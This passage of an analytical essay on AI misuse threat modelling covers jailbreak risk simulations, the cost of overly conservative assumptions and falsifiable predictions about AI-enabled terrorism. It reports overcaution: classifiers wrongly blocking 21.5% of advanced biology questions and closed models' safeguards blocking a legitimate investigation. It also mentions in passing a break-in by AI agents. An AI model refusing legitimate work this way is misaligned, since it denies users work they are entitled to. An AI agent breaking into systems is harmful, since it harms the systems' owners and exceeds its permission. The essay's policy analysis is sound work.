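The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts. This fixed-threat assumption is least plausible after a jailbreak, since a widely publicised one could attract people who had given up or never started. Suppose, for simplicity, that risk rises linearly. If new attackers made it rise three times as fast, it would reach the threshold in one month instead of three, which is how long the developer needs to respond. At six times the rate, it would take two weeks, half the time the developer needs.

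Newcomers would not affect the risk immediately, because nobody in the model succeeds in less than two weeks. The margin is therefore safest for slow projects such as making a virus. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach probably wouldn't work for attacks that take only days, and leave those for future research.

A developer could improve the simulation by running it with twice, five times and ten times as many attempts after the jailbreak. The developer would then know how large an increase its response plan could withstand, without having to predict how large the increase would be.

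### The cost of too much caution

Assuming the worst about every uncertain factor can produce a far too cautious estimate, because the cautious assumptions multiply. If an analyst took the top of all five of Righetti's ranges for STEM graduates, the result would be about 2,500 times the median estimate. That is more than 50 times the top of the 90% interval for the product, which is already a cautious estimate at about 48 times the median. The gap is so large because all five factors are very unlikely to be that high at once.

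Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. Their method relies on making every assumption conservative, so the warning applies to it too. It would be better to use a realistic range for each assumption, combine the ranges, and then choose a cautious estimate from the combined range. This also lets readers see how cautious the estimate is.

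Legitimate users bear much of the burden. When Anthropic tested a quick way to retrain its classifiers on newly reported jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the classifiers also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought extra training on harmless biology could probably reduce these errors. It also argued that its policy did not call for extraordinary restrictions whose burdens were out of proportion to their benefits.

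Safeguards that block defenders can help attackers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents. The models' safeguards wrongly flagged the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

Analysts may also have overestimated the attackers themselves. According to *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, many expected threats are still based more on speculative worst cases than on demonstrated use. Terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. This is a good reason to doubt that many will attempt advanced biology, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, because chatbots are gaining these same qualities.

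The right amount of caution depends partly on whether the developer can undo a mistake. A company can loosen a classifier on its own servers that blocks too much, and the harm from the delay is usually limited. It cannot take back the weights of a dangerous model once it has released them. Worst-case assumptions are therefore easier to justify for open-weight releases than for every setting of a closed model's classifiers.

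### Predictions that could prove a threat model wrong

Developers can argue indefinitely about whether an assumption is too cautious unless the assumption implies something they can check. A pre-mortem, in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why, can produce falsifiable predictions. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by Casper and three co-authors, ends with nine of them about how the first major attack with cyber, biological or chemical weapons may happen.

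A major event here is a terrorism incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the AI model involved to be either open-weight or closed but poorly protected. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that part of the reasoning is that a developer using all the available safeguards can make a closed model very secure against consistent misuse.

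Someone whose threat model concentrates on jailbreaks of the best-protected models would expect something different, so the first event will be evidence about which view is right. It will be stronger evidence if it contradicts Casper's prediction than if it matches it. Suppose that a weakly protected model has a 90% chance of being involved if Casper's view is correct and a 60% chance if it is not. An attack with such a model would multiply the odds in favour of Casper's view by only 1.5, while an attack with a well-protected model would divide them by four.

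The definition could cause disputes. A ransomware gang that did $2 billion of damage for profit might not count as terrorists, and investigators might disagree about how much an attacker's chatbot had contributed. More seriously, nobody can check a prediction about the first catastrophe until it happens.

Predictions about capabilities are easier to check. Casper also said that open-weight models reliably stay about six months behind closed ones, so an open-weight model might match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. If none does, developers who assumed a six-month gap will have reason to assume a longer one.

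Neither kind of prediction tests an assumption about the number of attackers. To test one, a developer could publish its detection methods and the number of accounts it expects to ban for serious misuse in the next six months, then report the actual number. The count would have the usual faults of account records. But a developer that predicted 400 bans and made 1,200 with the same methods would have to explain the difference, and one possible explanation is that more people were attacking.
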